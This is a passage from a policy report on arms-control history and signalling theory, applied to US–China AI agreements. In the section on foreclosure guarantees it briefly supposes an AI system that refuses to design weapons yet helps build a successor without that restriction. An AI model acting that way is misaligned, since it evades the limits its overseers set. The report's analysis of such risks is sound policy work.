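In Cameron's account (*What History Can Teach*, 2020), the two governments compromised in the second half of 1966. Washington quietly dropped the fleet, and Moscow did not insist that it publicly disown the idea. Moscow also accepted a permanent West German seat on a NATO committee on nuclear matters, and stopped asking for treaty language against an existing arrangement under which allied crews trained to deliver American weapons in wartime. These compromises cleared the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

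The evidence for learning is better here than for Pugwash, because historians can trace the concessions from one draft to the next. It still does not isolate the effect of talking. China had tested a bomb in October 1964, and according to Cameron, the superpowers compromised only after further signs that India might follow. Both feared the spread of nuclear weapons, and the talks let each learn the least the other would accept.

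### Unofficial talks on AI

American and Chinese experts now meet hoping to repeat what Pugwash did. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue on AI and security since 2019, which has reached its fourteenth round. The participants have spent some of their time on a shared glossary of AI terms, which matters because American and Soviet diplomats quarrelled for years over what "control" meant.

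The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, argued in September 2026 that the two countries should make a habit of talking. Such a habit can be useful even without the changes of mind that Adler's theory requires. Officials who already know their counterparts will waste less time in an emergency working out whom to call and whether to believe them.

The AI talks, though, lack the kind of definite claim that the Americans brought to the Pugwash meeting at Udaipur, which concerned a particular weapon and which a Soviet physicist could check with his own calculations. The nearest equivalent for AI is the idea that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Biden and Xi had both affirmed by the end of 2024. For most other uses of AI, nobody has yet shown which kind of restraint would make both countries safer, so there is less to teach.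 Chinese participants probably depend on official approval much as the Soviet ones did, but by Evangelista's reasoning this doesn't justify dismissing them and may even be a reason to include them.

### Agreements as a way of competing

The other reply to the sceptics doesn't depend on rivals coming to think alike. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, John Maurer (2018) points out that people want different things from arms control because they disagree about what causes war. Those who blame armies and arms manufacturers want disarmament, which would weaken both. Those who blame particular weapons, as Schelling and Halperin did, want stability. Those who blame particular states want advantage, meaning an agreement that leaves the dangerous state weaker and the peaceful one stronger.

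Maurer thinks it is reasonable to seek advantage through arms control, even though it may look like cheating, because restraining a country that is likely to start wars makes war less likely. Each government tends to portray its rival as the dangerous one.

It is less clear why a rival would sign such an agreement. Maurer gives several possible reasons. A government may be careless enough to fall for a trick, or its leader may need a success at home. Each side may gain in a different place. In the naval treaty of 1922, for example, Japan accepted six tons of battleship for every ten American tons, but the United States promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan very strong in its own waters. Or the two governments may predict different futures, each expecting the agreement to favour it in the end.

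Adler and Maurer both treat the ABM Treaty as their best case, Adler for learning and Maurer for advantage. The Johnson administration first proposed limits on missile defence, largely to avoid an expensive arms race. President Richard Nixon, who took office in 1969, had different plans. His Defence Secretary, Melvin Laird, and Laird's deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a defence far better than anything the Soviet Union could build. They wanted to start with the Safeguard system, at twelve sites.

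Many in Congress opposed the missile defence programme, and in August 1969 funding for its first phase passed the Senate only because the Vice-President broke a tie. Laird and Packard concluded that they would get about two sites in the near future, and began to argue for a treaty limiting Moscow to the same number. The State Department and the government's arms control agency had wanted strict limits all along because they thought defences were dangerous. Officials who disagreed about almost everything could therefore support the same offer, which the United States made in April 1970. The Soviet Union accepted the principle at once.

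Laird and Packard then had second thoughts. In the summer of 1970 the Senate seemed willing to pay for more sites, and by 1971 the Pentagon wanted four American sites for every Soviet one. The American delegation pressed this demand for most of a year and fell back to two for one, while the Soviet delegation stuck to the offer it had already accepted. The Pentagon's next plan would have allowed the United States thousands of small interceptors and left the Soviet Union with its single site around Moscow. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger decided that the Soviets would accept only equal terms. The treaty that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in May 1972 allowed each country two sites, which they later cut to one.

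This episode looks like the United States' 1956 retreat from its own troop ceilings, except that this time the President overruled the officials who wanted to retreat. The Pentagon did gain a lot from the treaty's detailed terms. The treaty allowed tests at agreed ranges and did not forbid research on more exotic technologies, as long as nobody tested them. It also let either party leave if its "supreme interests" were at stake, a clause that the Soviet delegates thought unnecessary.

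Some American officials had wanted to ban missile defences altogether. They pointed out that a complete ban would be easier to verify, because any test would be a violation. The Pentagon's civilians agreed but still preferred the looser treaty. They accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating to keep their own programme going, which suggests that stability was not their main concern.

### What SALT I capped and what it left alone

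SALT I consisted of the ABM Treaty and a five-year Interim Agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The Interim Agreement left the United States with just over 1,050 launchers on land and 656 on submarines, and the Soviet Union with 1,618 on land and 740 on submarines. If they scrapped older launchers, the United States could have up to 710 on submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950. Judged by these numbers alone, the agreement was a poor bargain for the United States, and Senator Henry Jackson attacked it on those grounds.

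But SALT I limited launchers, not warheads, and American engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile and send each to a different target. The administration expected to have around 3,200 of these warheads when the agreement expired in 1977. The administration also continued with a new land-based missile (the MX), a new submarine missile (Trident) and a new bomber (the B-1).

According to Cameron, Nixon signed because it was the best deal he could get. Soviet forces were growing fast, the Vietnam War had turned Congress against new weapons, and he needed a diplomatic success before the 1972 election. A cap on launchers would stop the Soviet build-up where it was quickest and move the competition into technology, where the United States was stronger. Laird insisted on the new weapons, and they helped win over conservatives.

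The weapons that SALT I left alone were arguably partly for show. They also served to reassure America's allies, who had to believe that Washington would fight a nuclear war on their behalf. Nixon himself doubted that it would. "No president could risk New York to save Tel Aviv or Bonn," he remarked a few weeks before signing the agreement. Yet he told his National Security Council that "to our allies and the public, appearances matter". Officials knew that the technological lead might be worth more as a symbol than in battle.

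Soviet motives appear to have been no purer. Moscow wanted above all to limit American missile defences, an area where it was behind, and it resisted American terms on the offensive missiles it was building fastest. Cameron cites the historian Vladislav Zubok's view that the Kremlin wanted to turn its growing military power into diplomatic prestige. Maurer finds the evidence on Soviet aims limited and mixed, but sees some reason to think Moscow wanted a margin of superiority too.

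Cameron adds that the superpowers were competing with other countries as well as with each other. Both wanted to keep West Germany and other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, and to calm discontent within their own alliances. The treaties of 1963, 1968 and 1972 served these purposes, and several of the countries affected resented them.

### Why "sincere or fake" is the wrong question here

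In April 1970 Laird wanted Moscow to accept the limit on defences because he saw no other way to hold the Soviet programme down. The offer was sincere by the usual definition, but it was also an attempt to gain an advantage over the Soviet Union. Laird was neither trying to make peace nor pretending to, a possibility the sceptics tend to overlook.

The United States had no single motive, as the State Department, the Pentagon and the White House backed the same text for different reasons. Kissinger himself held two views. In May 1969 he wrote to Nixon that an agreement might preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". Maurer thinks that combining such motives is the usual way to build enough support for a treaty, especially if each faction can get what it wants at a different time. In 1972 one group got limits immediately, and the other got the right to try again later.

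This account of arms control shares a weakness with Nogee's theory of the joker. Almost any limit gives somebody an advantage, so it is hard to imagine an agreement that would count against it. Laird and Packard also came to support a strict treaty only after opposition in Congress convinced them that they would not get all twelve sites soon. They may have been making the best of a setback, and talking of advantage to console themselves and their allies. And a government that seeks an advantage can misjudge where it lies. In the 1970s the Soviet Union put multiple warheads on its own missiles, which were larger than American ones and could carry more of them. By the 1980s, Washington wanted to cut those heavy missiles more than any others.

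Even so, the competitive view explains why negotiators haggled over numbers while both countries built faster and more accurate weapons, exactly the ones that made a first strike tempting. This puzzled the other school, and in the winter of 1985 Schelling complained that arms control had "gone off the tracks". Neglecting those weapons was a strange oversight if the purpose of SALT I was stability, but it was intentional if American officials wanted to keep their lead in technology.

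The next round of talks, the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) of the 1980s, is also evidence that rivals can use the same words without agreeing on what they mean. Both governments said they wanted "strategic stability". In Cameron's 2025 account, the Reagan administration used the phrase to mean cuts in heavy Soviet missiles, and described its own new missiles and planned missile defences as stabilising. Moscow used it to mean that each country should stay vulnerable to the other, with limits on advanced weapons of both kinds. The 1991 treaty was much closer to the American version, though under its preamble stability is in the interest of both countries.

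The Soviet position in START was close to the one that American scientists had brought to Udaipur twenty years earlier. This could mean that the lesson had lasted longer in Moscow than in Washington. The Soviet government could also have found the argument convenient, since the same doctrine now helped protect it from the American weapons it feared most. A government will say much the same thing in either case, at least until the argument starts to work against its interests.

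An agreement made for competitive reasons may not last once those reasons are gone. By the late 1990s many of the American officials who thought like Laird believed that missile defence was ready for serious testing. The Clinton administration asked Russia to amend the ABM Treaty, but Russia refused. In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave under the withdrawal clause that the Pentagon had insisted on. Supporters of stability called this a betrayal. Maurer sees it as in some ways the natural end of the plan, because the treaty had held back the other side's defences until the Americans were ready to build their own.

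Still, this fragile treaty lasted about thirty years. Its other supporters included disarmament advocates, who took it up in the 1980s as a basis for deep cuts in missiles. Reagan's officials tried to reinterpret the text to allow more testing, but the technology was not advanced enough to make leaving the treaty worthwhile.

Some Chinese experts suspect that the United States plans to lock their country into second place in AI, which is roughly what Laird wanted to do to the Soviet Union. He would have signed such an agreement and kept it for as long as it suited him. Washington has the same reason to wonder whether Beijing would accept limits only until it caught up. Even if either suspicion is correct, a treaty could still be worthwhile if it held for long enough and each side gained something in the meantime.

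## When a rival's words can be believed

Washington cannot rely on Beijing's word that it would keep an AI agreement, because Beijing would say so whatever it intended, and Beijing has the same problem with Washington. Economists study this problem as a signalling game, in which a sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message about it before the receiver acts. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) compares a doctor's framed diploma with a telephone message from an old friend. A doctor who forges a diploma risks heavy penalties, while anyone can leave a misleading message without penalty. Most of what governments tell each other is closer to the telephone message.

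### What free talk can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a sensible government should not ignore everything its rival says.

Suppose an AI accident in one country may spread to a rival. The country where it began (the sender) knows how serious it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rival (the receiver) knows only that every value is equally likely. After hearing the sender's warning, the receiver chooses how drastically to respond on the same scale, for instance by shutting down parts of its own networks. The receiver wants its response to match the danger. The sender wants the response to exceed the danger by a fixed amount b, its bias, perhaps because a shutdown also slows down a competitor, but it does not want a panic, which could hurt both countries. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the response and its ideal, and both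 sides know b.

The sender cannot simply report the number. If the receiver took reports at face value, a sender with a bias of 0.05 and a danger of 0.40 would report 0.45 and get exactly the response it wanted. The receiver would anticipate this and stop taking reports at face value.

Vaguer language can still be believed. Suppose the sender uses only the words "low", "medium" and "high". Each word covers a range of values, and the receiver responds at the middle of that range. A sender whose information falls exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring words, or it would want to use one of them outside its range. The sender's ideal response is the boundary plus b, so that point must lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the ranges were equal, the midpoints would average to the boundary itself. To raise that average by b while the boundary stays fixed, the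 upper midpoint must rise by 2b, which means the top of the upper range must rise by 4b. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare uses this reasoning to derive the general rule that each range must be 4b longer than the one below it.

With b at 0.05, each range is 0.2 longer than the last. If the shortest has length x, then x + (x + 0.2) + (x + 0.4) = 1, so x is 0.133 and the breaks are at 0.133 and 0.467.

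| Word | Danger | Receiver's response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| High | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

A sender who knows that the danger is exactly 0.467 would like a response of 0.517. Saying "medium" produces a response of 0.300 and saying "high" produces 0.733, so both miss by about 0.217. If the danger is slightly lower, the sender truthfully says "medium" despite its bias, because "high" is the only exaggeration available and would overshoot the response it wants by more than "medium" falls short.

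With no message, the receiver's best response would be 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.083. The three words cut that error to 0.016. The sender gains as well, because it cannot raise the average response of a receiver who discounts properly and so may as well help the receiver to be accurate.

A fourth word is impossible at this bias, since the four ranges would add up to more than 1. In general, N words require b to be smaller than 1/(2N(N − 1)), which is 1/12 for three words and 1/4 for two. From 0.25 upwards the receiver learns nothing, whatever the sender says. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found mistakes in the original proof that such ranges exist, but the theorem itself is correct.)

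Talk is therefore more informative when the two sides share more interests. Two governments that agree on little else may still learn a good deal from each other's accident warnings, because neither wants the other to overreact. Promises of restraint are harder to believe. Sobel shows that cheap talk conveys nothing when a job applicant wants the highest possible wage, because the applicant will claim to be able whether or not it is true. A government that wants its rival to hold back as much as possible, whatever the facts, is in the same position when it promises to hold back too.

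Two sides can fail to communicate even when they want exactly the same thing. Every cheap-talk game has what theorists call a babbling equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores all messages. The sender then has no reason to choose them with care, so the receiver is right to ignore them. A dialogue that produces nothing is therefore weak evidence that the parties' interests conflict, since they may only have got used to ignoring each other.

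The model assumes a single issue and a bias that both sides know, but real negotiations cover many issues. Sobel describes work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a sender can credibly rank the issues even though nobody would believe its statements about any single issue. A delegation reveals nothing by calling every clause vital, but if it names the clause it cares about most, it admits that it cares less about the others.

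Ordinary diplomacy can also be informative because governments deal with each other repeatedly. In *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005), the political scientist Anne Sartori argued that a state caught bluffing will find it harder to convince other governments in the next dispute. A state will therefore concede honestly on small matters so that it is believed on large ones. On this view, diplomacy is not strictly cheap talk, since a lie can hurt the state that tells it. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* builds the same idea into the Crawford–Sobel model by adding a penalty for lying. But Sartori's argument requires that rivals can discover the lie and that the liar will still need to be believed later, and neither is certain in AI.

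### Acts that a bluffer would avoid

Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), and later writers have built on the distinction. A signal, such as a diplomatic note, has meaning only because the parties share an understanding of it, and a deceiver can send one as easily as an honest state. An index is a statement or act that seems to be evidence in itself, because observers think it is tied to the state's capabilities or intentions. Test flights, for example, are an index of a missile programme. Jervis warned that states can manipulate indices too, once they know what their rivals are watching. A costly signal, as economists use the term, is closer to his index than to his signal.

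Jervis was puzzled that states rely so much on gestures that a bluffer could copy. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, quotes his remark that President Kennedy's moves in the 1961 Berlin crisis hardly improved the American military position "and they were cheap".

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders can make a statement credible. They can sink costs by spending money or effort they cannot recover, as when they mobilise troops. Or they can tie their hands by creating a penalty they face only if they break their word. Fearon mainly had in mind voters' anger at a leader who backs down, which political scientists call an audience cost.

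In either case, the signal must be a greater burden for a bluffer than for someone sincere. Sobel's standard illustration is education. An employer can infer from a degree that a worker is able, even if the worker learned nothing useful, provided that abler people find it easier to get one. If everyone found it equally easy, everyone would get one and employers could infer nothing from it. Foreign inspection is a good signal because it likewise hurts a cheat far more than a state that complies.

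Quek noticed that Fearon's two types of signal differ both in when the sender takes the loss and in whether the loss depends on the sender's later conduct. Combining these differences gives four types.

| Type of cost | When the state pays | Does its later conduct matter? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Building a base abroad |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise |
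| Instalment | Later | No | Maintaining the base |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, it recovers something by keeping its word | Building bomb shelters before a threatened war |

He tested them in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited online. Each read that Country X had threatened war over a piece of territory, and that the threat's cost to X was 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. For sunk costs, tied hands and instalments, a cost of 2 made the threat no more believable than a cost of 0, while a cost of 10 made it much more so. Only reducible costs made the threat more believable even at 2. The participants were members of the public judging a threat in a very bare story, not officials judging a promise, but the results suggest that token sacrifices may not make a country's words more believable.

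The historical evidence for tied hands is weak in places. Quek cites Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little sign that audience costs decided any of them. The types of signal also mix in practice. Leaders never bluff in Fearon's pure cases, but Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) points out that mobilising troops both costs money and improves the chance of winning. Bluffing becomes possible once a model includes both effects.

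Most of this work is about threats. Andrew Kydd applied it to reassurance in a 2000 article, *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, using the end of the Cold War as an example. A state that wants to prove itself trustworthy makes a concession that leaves it somewhat exposed. The concession has to be large enough that a state planning to exploit its rival would be unwilling to make it, but small enough that a trustworthy state will risk it before knowing whether its rival is trustworthy too. There may be no concession that meets both conditions, in which case two governments that would both have kept an agreement will never learn that about each other.

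### How far a belief should move

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, can show how much a rival's warm statement should change a government's belief in its sincerity. In this invented example, a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival is sincere about an AI agreement. It also thinks that 90 per cent of sincere states would issue a warm statement, and that 80 per cent of insincere ones would do the same. Out of 100 such rivals, 27 of the 30 sincere ones would issue the statement, as would 56 of the 70 insincere ones. The statement therefore comes from a sincere state in 27 cases out of 83, and the government's estimate should rise from 30 to 33 per cent.

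Now let the rival do something that 60 per cent of sincere states would do and only 10 per cent of insincere ones, such as admitting inspectors. That describes 18 sincere states and 7 insincere ones:

P(sincere | act) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.72

What a state gives up by performing the act matters only if it makes sincere and insincere states differ in how often they perform it. Even an act that requires an enormous sacrifice leaves the belief at 0.30 if both kinds of state would perform it equally often. If bluffers learn to perform the act 40 per cent of the time, the belief rises only to 0.39. With the original percentages, a government that started by giving its rival a 5 per cent chance of sincerity would move to 24 per cent on seeing the act, and would probably go on preparing for the worst.

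Refusing to make the easy statement is more informative than making it. Only 3 sincere states and 14 insincere ones stay silent, so silence lowers the estimated probability that a state is sincere from 0.30 to 0.18. This may partly explain why nearly every government signs a mild declaration. Signing earns a government little credit, but it would have to explain why it didn't sign.

### Promises about a power that nobody has yet

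Ordinary signalling theory assumes that a state making a promise will be roughly the same state when the time comes to keep it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026), who work at the AI policy institutes GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, drop that assumption. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them as independent countries, which they call "trampling". They doubt that AI will make trampling possible, but a rival that thought it possible might attack while it still could, so the United States would have reason to reassure it anyway.

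They identify two problems. The first, the power shift problem, is that a penalty that hurts today may not matter to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Foreign disapproval works because other states can retaliate later, and a dominant state might not care if they do. The second is that American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained by it.

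The type shift problem is that intentions change, so even proof that a government is sincere now cannot remove a rival's fear that it will turn aggressive later. Leaders leave office, and those who stay may become more ambitious once they can gain more. In the paper's model, a rival holds back from a preventive war only if the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive is at most c/V, where c is the harm the war would do to the rival and V is the harm domination would do to it. If domination would be twenty times as bad as the war, even a 6 per cent chance is too high.

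Patell and Guest then take Quek's four types of cost in turn. Sunk and instalment costs fail completely in their model because an aggressive state has more reason to bear them than a restrained one. Both gain peace if they avoid a preventive war, but the aggressive state also gains domination later. It would therefore accept any cost that the restrained state would.

A state that ties its hands by attaching a penalty to breaking a promise can be believed if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking it. Even then, the rival usually learns nothing about the state's motives, because sincere and insincere states both make the promise and keep it. Their compliance may be enough for an agreement, which is a reason not to make sincerity the only test.

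They think reducible costs are more promising. For example, a government could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control, use them remotely, and forfeit them if it attacked. But the stake would have to be enormous, and a country strong enough to overpower its rivals might be strong enough to take the chips back.

They also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which go beyond signals and would make the feared act impossible. One example would be AI systems that reliably refused to design certain weapons. But developers cannot yet make systems refuse reliably, and a rival would have to confirm that the known systems refused and that no secret systems existed. A system that refused to design weapons might also help build a successor without that restriction.

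These gloomy results come from the worst case, in which the rival is sure that the United States will gain overwhelming power. Patell and Guest say that real governments would be much less certain, which makes restraint easier to demonstrate, because the United States need only keep the rival's fear below the level at which it would go to war. If the rival expected the lead to be temporary, the promise would also not need to last as long. They discuss only American promises, but the same reasoning would apply to a China that was about to pull ahead. Most agreements now under discussion concern accidents, information or particular military uses. Cheating on those would gain a country much less than world domination, so ordinary penalties are more likely to outweigh the gain.

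Patell and Guest consider private diplomatic assurances a textbook example of cheap talk, but they still value diplomacy. Years of contact provide some noisy evidence of what officials want, and repeated assurances help against the type shift problem because a change in them would be noticeable.

### Six marks of a serious offer

The evidence above suggests six signs that a rival may be sincere, which this report has compiled into the checklist below. No one has validated them as a scale, and a clever bluffer could fake any of them, so they are not a test of sincerity.

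Cost comes first because of the Bayes example. The relevant cost is how much the act would hurt an insincere state, which may have little to do with the money spent. The simplest way to fake sincerity is to sacrifice something the state had already decided to give up, such as obsolete missiles or a data centre due for replacement. An insincere state can also accept a real loss if it stands to gain enough.

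Precise duties matter because nobody can catch a government breaking a vague promise, so a vague promise does not constrain it. But a government that is bluffing can be precise about the wrong thing. It might accept an exact limit on the size of AI models, knowing that its own engineers can get the same capability from smaller ones. SALT I set exact limits on missile launchers, but the number of warheads grew.

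The third test of sincerity is what the proposer does when the other side accepts, because a bluffer must then deliver or back away. But a patient bluffer can agree "in principle" and let the experts argue for years, or leave it to a parliament or an ally to block the agreement. Backing away does not prove bad faith, since the officials who wrote the offer may since have lost an argument at home.

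A promise is checkable if the other side can find out whether it is kept. Sobel discusses games in which a sender can prove its claims but cannot lie. In the simplest of these games, all the information comes out, because the sender with the best news reveals it, then the one with the next best, and so on until the receiver takes silence as a sign of bad news. Sobel also points out that some claims cannot be proved. A pianist can prove by playing that she is at least as good as she claims, but she cannot prove that she is no better, because she might be making mistakes on purpose. A state that promises not to have something faces the same problem, since it could open every declared laboratory to inspectors and do the forbidden work in another. Honest states may also refuse inspection to protect unrelated secrets.

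Machinery is an agreement's staff, mandate and private working meetings. Staff are an instalment cost, though usually a small one. Private meetings matter more because delegates have less reason to perform without an audience, and regular meetings give each side a chance to catch the other in a lie. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that institutions can influence states both by committing them and by serving as costly signals, two roles that scholars had often confused. A government can easily fake machinery by sending officials who have no authority to agree to anything, or by using the meetings to collect intelligence.

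The last mark is whether a government changes its programmes, budgets and rules after signing. This mark is the closest to Jervis's indices and the slowest to appear. A government can fake it by cancelling a project that was failing anyway, or by moving the work to a secret agency or a private company. It can also comply fully until it is strong enough to stop, which is what worries Patell and Guest.

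A government can fake one of the six marks fairly easily, but faking all six for years is hard and would mean carrying out much of the agreement.

How many of the six marks an agreement needs depends on what a bluffer would gain from it. When the two sides' interests mostly coincide, as in the accident example, even cheap talk is informative, so a low score on cost matters little. A hotline costs almost nothing, but neither government has much to gain by pretending to want one. A promise to stop short of a decisive weapon would need nearly all six marks.

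## The 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy

In June 1946 the American and Soviet governments proposed, five days apart, that no country should have atomic bombs. The United States already had a few bombs and the factories to make more, while the Soviet Union had neither. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945.

In December 1945 the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to propose a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission as a forum for talks, and the General Assembly created it on 24 January 1946 without a dissenting vote. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, notes that at the Soviet Union's request, the Commission would answer on security questions to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

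### The Acheson–Lilienthal Report

Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired the committee that prepared the American position. The committee relied on a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, taught the other consultants the science and wrote most of their report. The State Department released the report in late March 1946.

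The board thought that inspection alone would fail. Making reactor fuel and making bomb material involve the same steps for most of the process, so an inspector at a national plant would have to judge what its owners meant to do with the product. The board therefore proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own these plants, along with the uranium mines, the refineries and every other dangerous operation. If an inspector found anyone else doing this work, that alone would prove a violation.

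The Authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would hold most of them if the system broke down. Governments could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which was to be made useless for bombs by mixing in another form of the same element. This part of the plan depended on technology that did not exist, and other scientists criticised it soon after the report came out.

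The order of events favoured the United States. Both countries would reveal information about their atomic work in stages, then hand over their plants in stages, and the Authority would receive the American bombs last. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the report did not say when the United States would stop making bombs, or whether it would destroy its existing ones or pass them to the United Nations. They think the omission about existing bombs was probably deliberate, because Americans disagreed about what to do with them.

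The report also left out punishment. According to OSTI's *International Control*, part of a US government history of the bomb project, the drafters did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* adds that they also avoided the question of the veto.

### What Baruch changed

In March President Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan at the United Nations. Truman chose him largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, and he spent the spring revising it.

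Accounts differ on how much Baruch changed the plan. The OSTI history identifies one major change, the insistence on punishment. Zaidi and Dafoe identify several, including a larger role for private companies in mining and refining, and an early survey of Soviet resources that would have put Moscow at a disadvantage. Baruch's 14 June speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), helps resolve some of this disagreement.

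Baruch wanted penalties for five offences, from owning a bomb illegally to interfering with the Authority's work, and he wanted them to be as certain and immediate as possible. He left the specific penalties to the treaty. He said that no great power should be able to veto the punishment of an atomic violation, but he left the veto in place for other matters. He argued that there would be no time for debate, since a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months.

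Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the Secretary of Commerce, Henry Wallace, thought this clause was pointless, for much the same reason. If a great power broke the treaty, the other parties would be free to do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, and a vote in the Security Council could not stop them. But Baruch kept telling the American public that the veto clause was vital, which left him little room to give it up.

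The veto protected Moscow from being outvoted by the United States and its friends, who had a majority on the Security Council. The Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, thought that any international authority would "in reality, probably" be American. The clause thus gave Washington little security and was almost certain to provoke a Soviet refusal, which is why Nogee later called it a joker. But Baruch may not have intended it as one. He seems to have believed what he said about punishment, and Zaidi and Dafoe treat his fixation on the veto as a misunderstanding.

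Baruch's speech made the survey of raw materials less one-sided than many later accounts do. He proposed that one of the Authority's "earliest purposes" should be to find out how much uranium and thorium the world had, including in the United States. The United States had something to hide too, because General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, had been secretly buying up the world's uranium. In December 1945 he claimed to control 97 per cent of world output.

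But the Soviet Union would still have lost more. In July 1946 Wallace wrote to Truman that Moscow had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Under the plan, it would have had to show both before Washington decided whether to continue. A list of Soviet mines and plants would also have given the United States a list of targets. There were grounds to fear an attack, because some senior American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb.

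Vannevar Bush, the government's chief wartime science administrator, had proposed the stages in November 1945, and the Acheson–Lilienthal Report kept them. Baruch set out the conditions for the last stage. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the nations had agreed on a system of control, put it into effective operation and set up punishments for violations. He added that a country giving up such a weapon also needed a guarantee against biological weapons and gas, and "perhaps - why not! - against war itself". Washington could have kept its bombs indefinitely if it had insisted on a guarantee against war.

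Zaidi and Dafoe say these arrangements amounted to a "hidden U.S. veto". The United States would have given up little in the early stages, so it could have abandoned the process halfway without losing much, but the Soviet Union could not have taken back what it had revealed.

In December, Baruch submitted recommendations that reduced this problem on paper. Gromyko (1946) forwarded them to Moscow in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*. The treaty would set out the stages, and the Commission, rather than the United States, would decide when each one was complete. This would have done little to reassure Soviet officials, who could expect to be outvoted in the Commission.

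### The Soviet ban

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented his government's plan on 19 June. *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) takes up three pages in the version printed by the United Nations. Its parties would promise never to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy any they had within three months of the treaty coming into force. They would also pass laws against violations within six months, according to a press report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (National Library of New Zealand). Two committees under the Security Council would arrange the exchange of scientific information and work out how to make sure governments complied, with everything subject to the veto.

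The Soviet plan therefore put disarmament before control, while the American plan did the reverse. Three months after the Soviet treaty took effect, the United States would have had no bombs. The Soviet Union would have had to end its secret programme, but nobody would have had the right to check that it had done so. Baruch had ruled out such a treaty in his speech five days earlier, saying that nobody would have faith in a ban without guarantees behind it.

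The United States was also demobilizing its army and had discharged nearly 7 million soldiers by April 1946. Wu cites the view that the bomb became more valuable to the American government as its army shrank. American planners thought only atomic weapons could offset the Soviet army in Europe.

The United States had far fewer atomic bombs than most officials supposed. A war plan of January 1946 assumed that the air force could use 196 bombs, but at the end of that year the country had about seven. The number was so secret that Truman was shocked to learn in 1947 how small it was. American negotiators were refusing to give up a very small arsenal, though the country's bomb factories did give it a real lead.

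Gromyko's position on enforcement was slightly stronger than its critics claimed. In July he defended the principle that states should punish violators within their own borders, according to *Soviet's Proposal* in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. But *Atomic Energy Control*, also in Papers Past, reports that at the end of that month he told a closed committee that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, and that anyone who said otherwise had misread the plan. It also reports him saying that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. The Soviet Union would have had little reason to fear sanctions it could veto, and without inspectors nobody would have known when to call for them.

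Baruch's team decided within days that the plan was unacceptable. They did not want to reject it openly that early in the talks, so they leaked their refusal to the press through "anonymous but reliable sources".

### From the summer deadlock to the December vote

The best evidence for the Soviet side is a set of cables from Stalin's papers, which the historian David Holloway describes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. On 12 October Skobel'tsyn complained to Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov and Lavrentii Beria, who ran the Soviet bomb project, that the delegation was stuck in "passive defense". Its position was weak because it seemed to oppose any kind of verification.

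In a speech to the General Assembly on 29 October, Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly and called for a ban on atomic weapons, but he did not mention inspection. On 7 November he told Stalin that the Americans were criticising this omission, and suggested adding a point that called for permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, within the framework of the Security Council. Stalin approved it two days later, commenting only that inspection of atomic energy should be separate from inspection of other arms cuts, since the first would be permanent and the second temporary.

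These cables show a government changing its offer because it was losing an argument. A propagandist would do that, but governments also make real concessions for the same reason. Stalin's comment seems to show him thinking about how the system would work. Holloway argues that Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, so it made sense for him to offer as coherent an alternative as possible. Holloway warns that Stalin's close attention to the talks does not mean he thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

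On 14 December Soviet and American delegates joined a unanimous vote for a general resolution on reducing armaments, which contained most of the wording Molotov wanted. Two weeks later they split over the Commission's report on atomic energy, which included Baruch's detailed recommendations.

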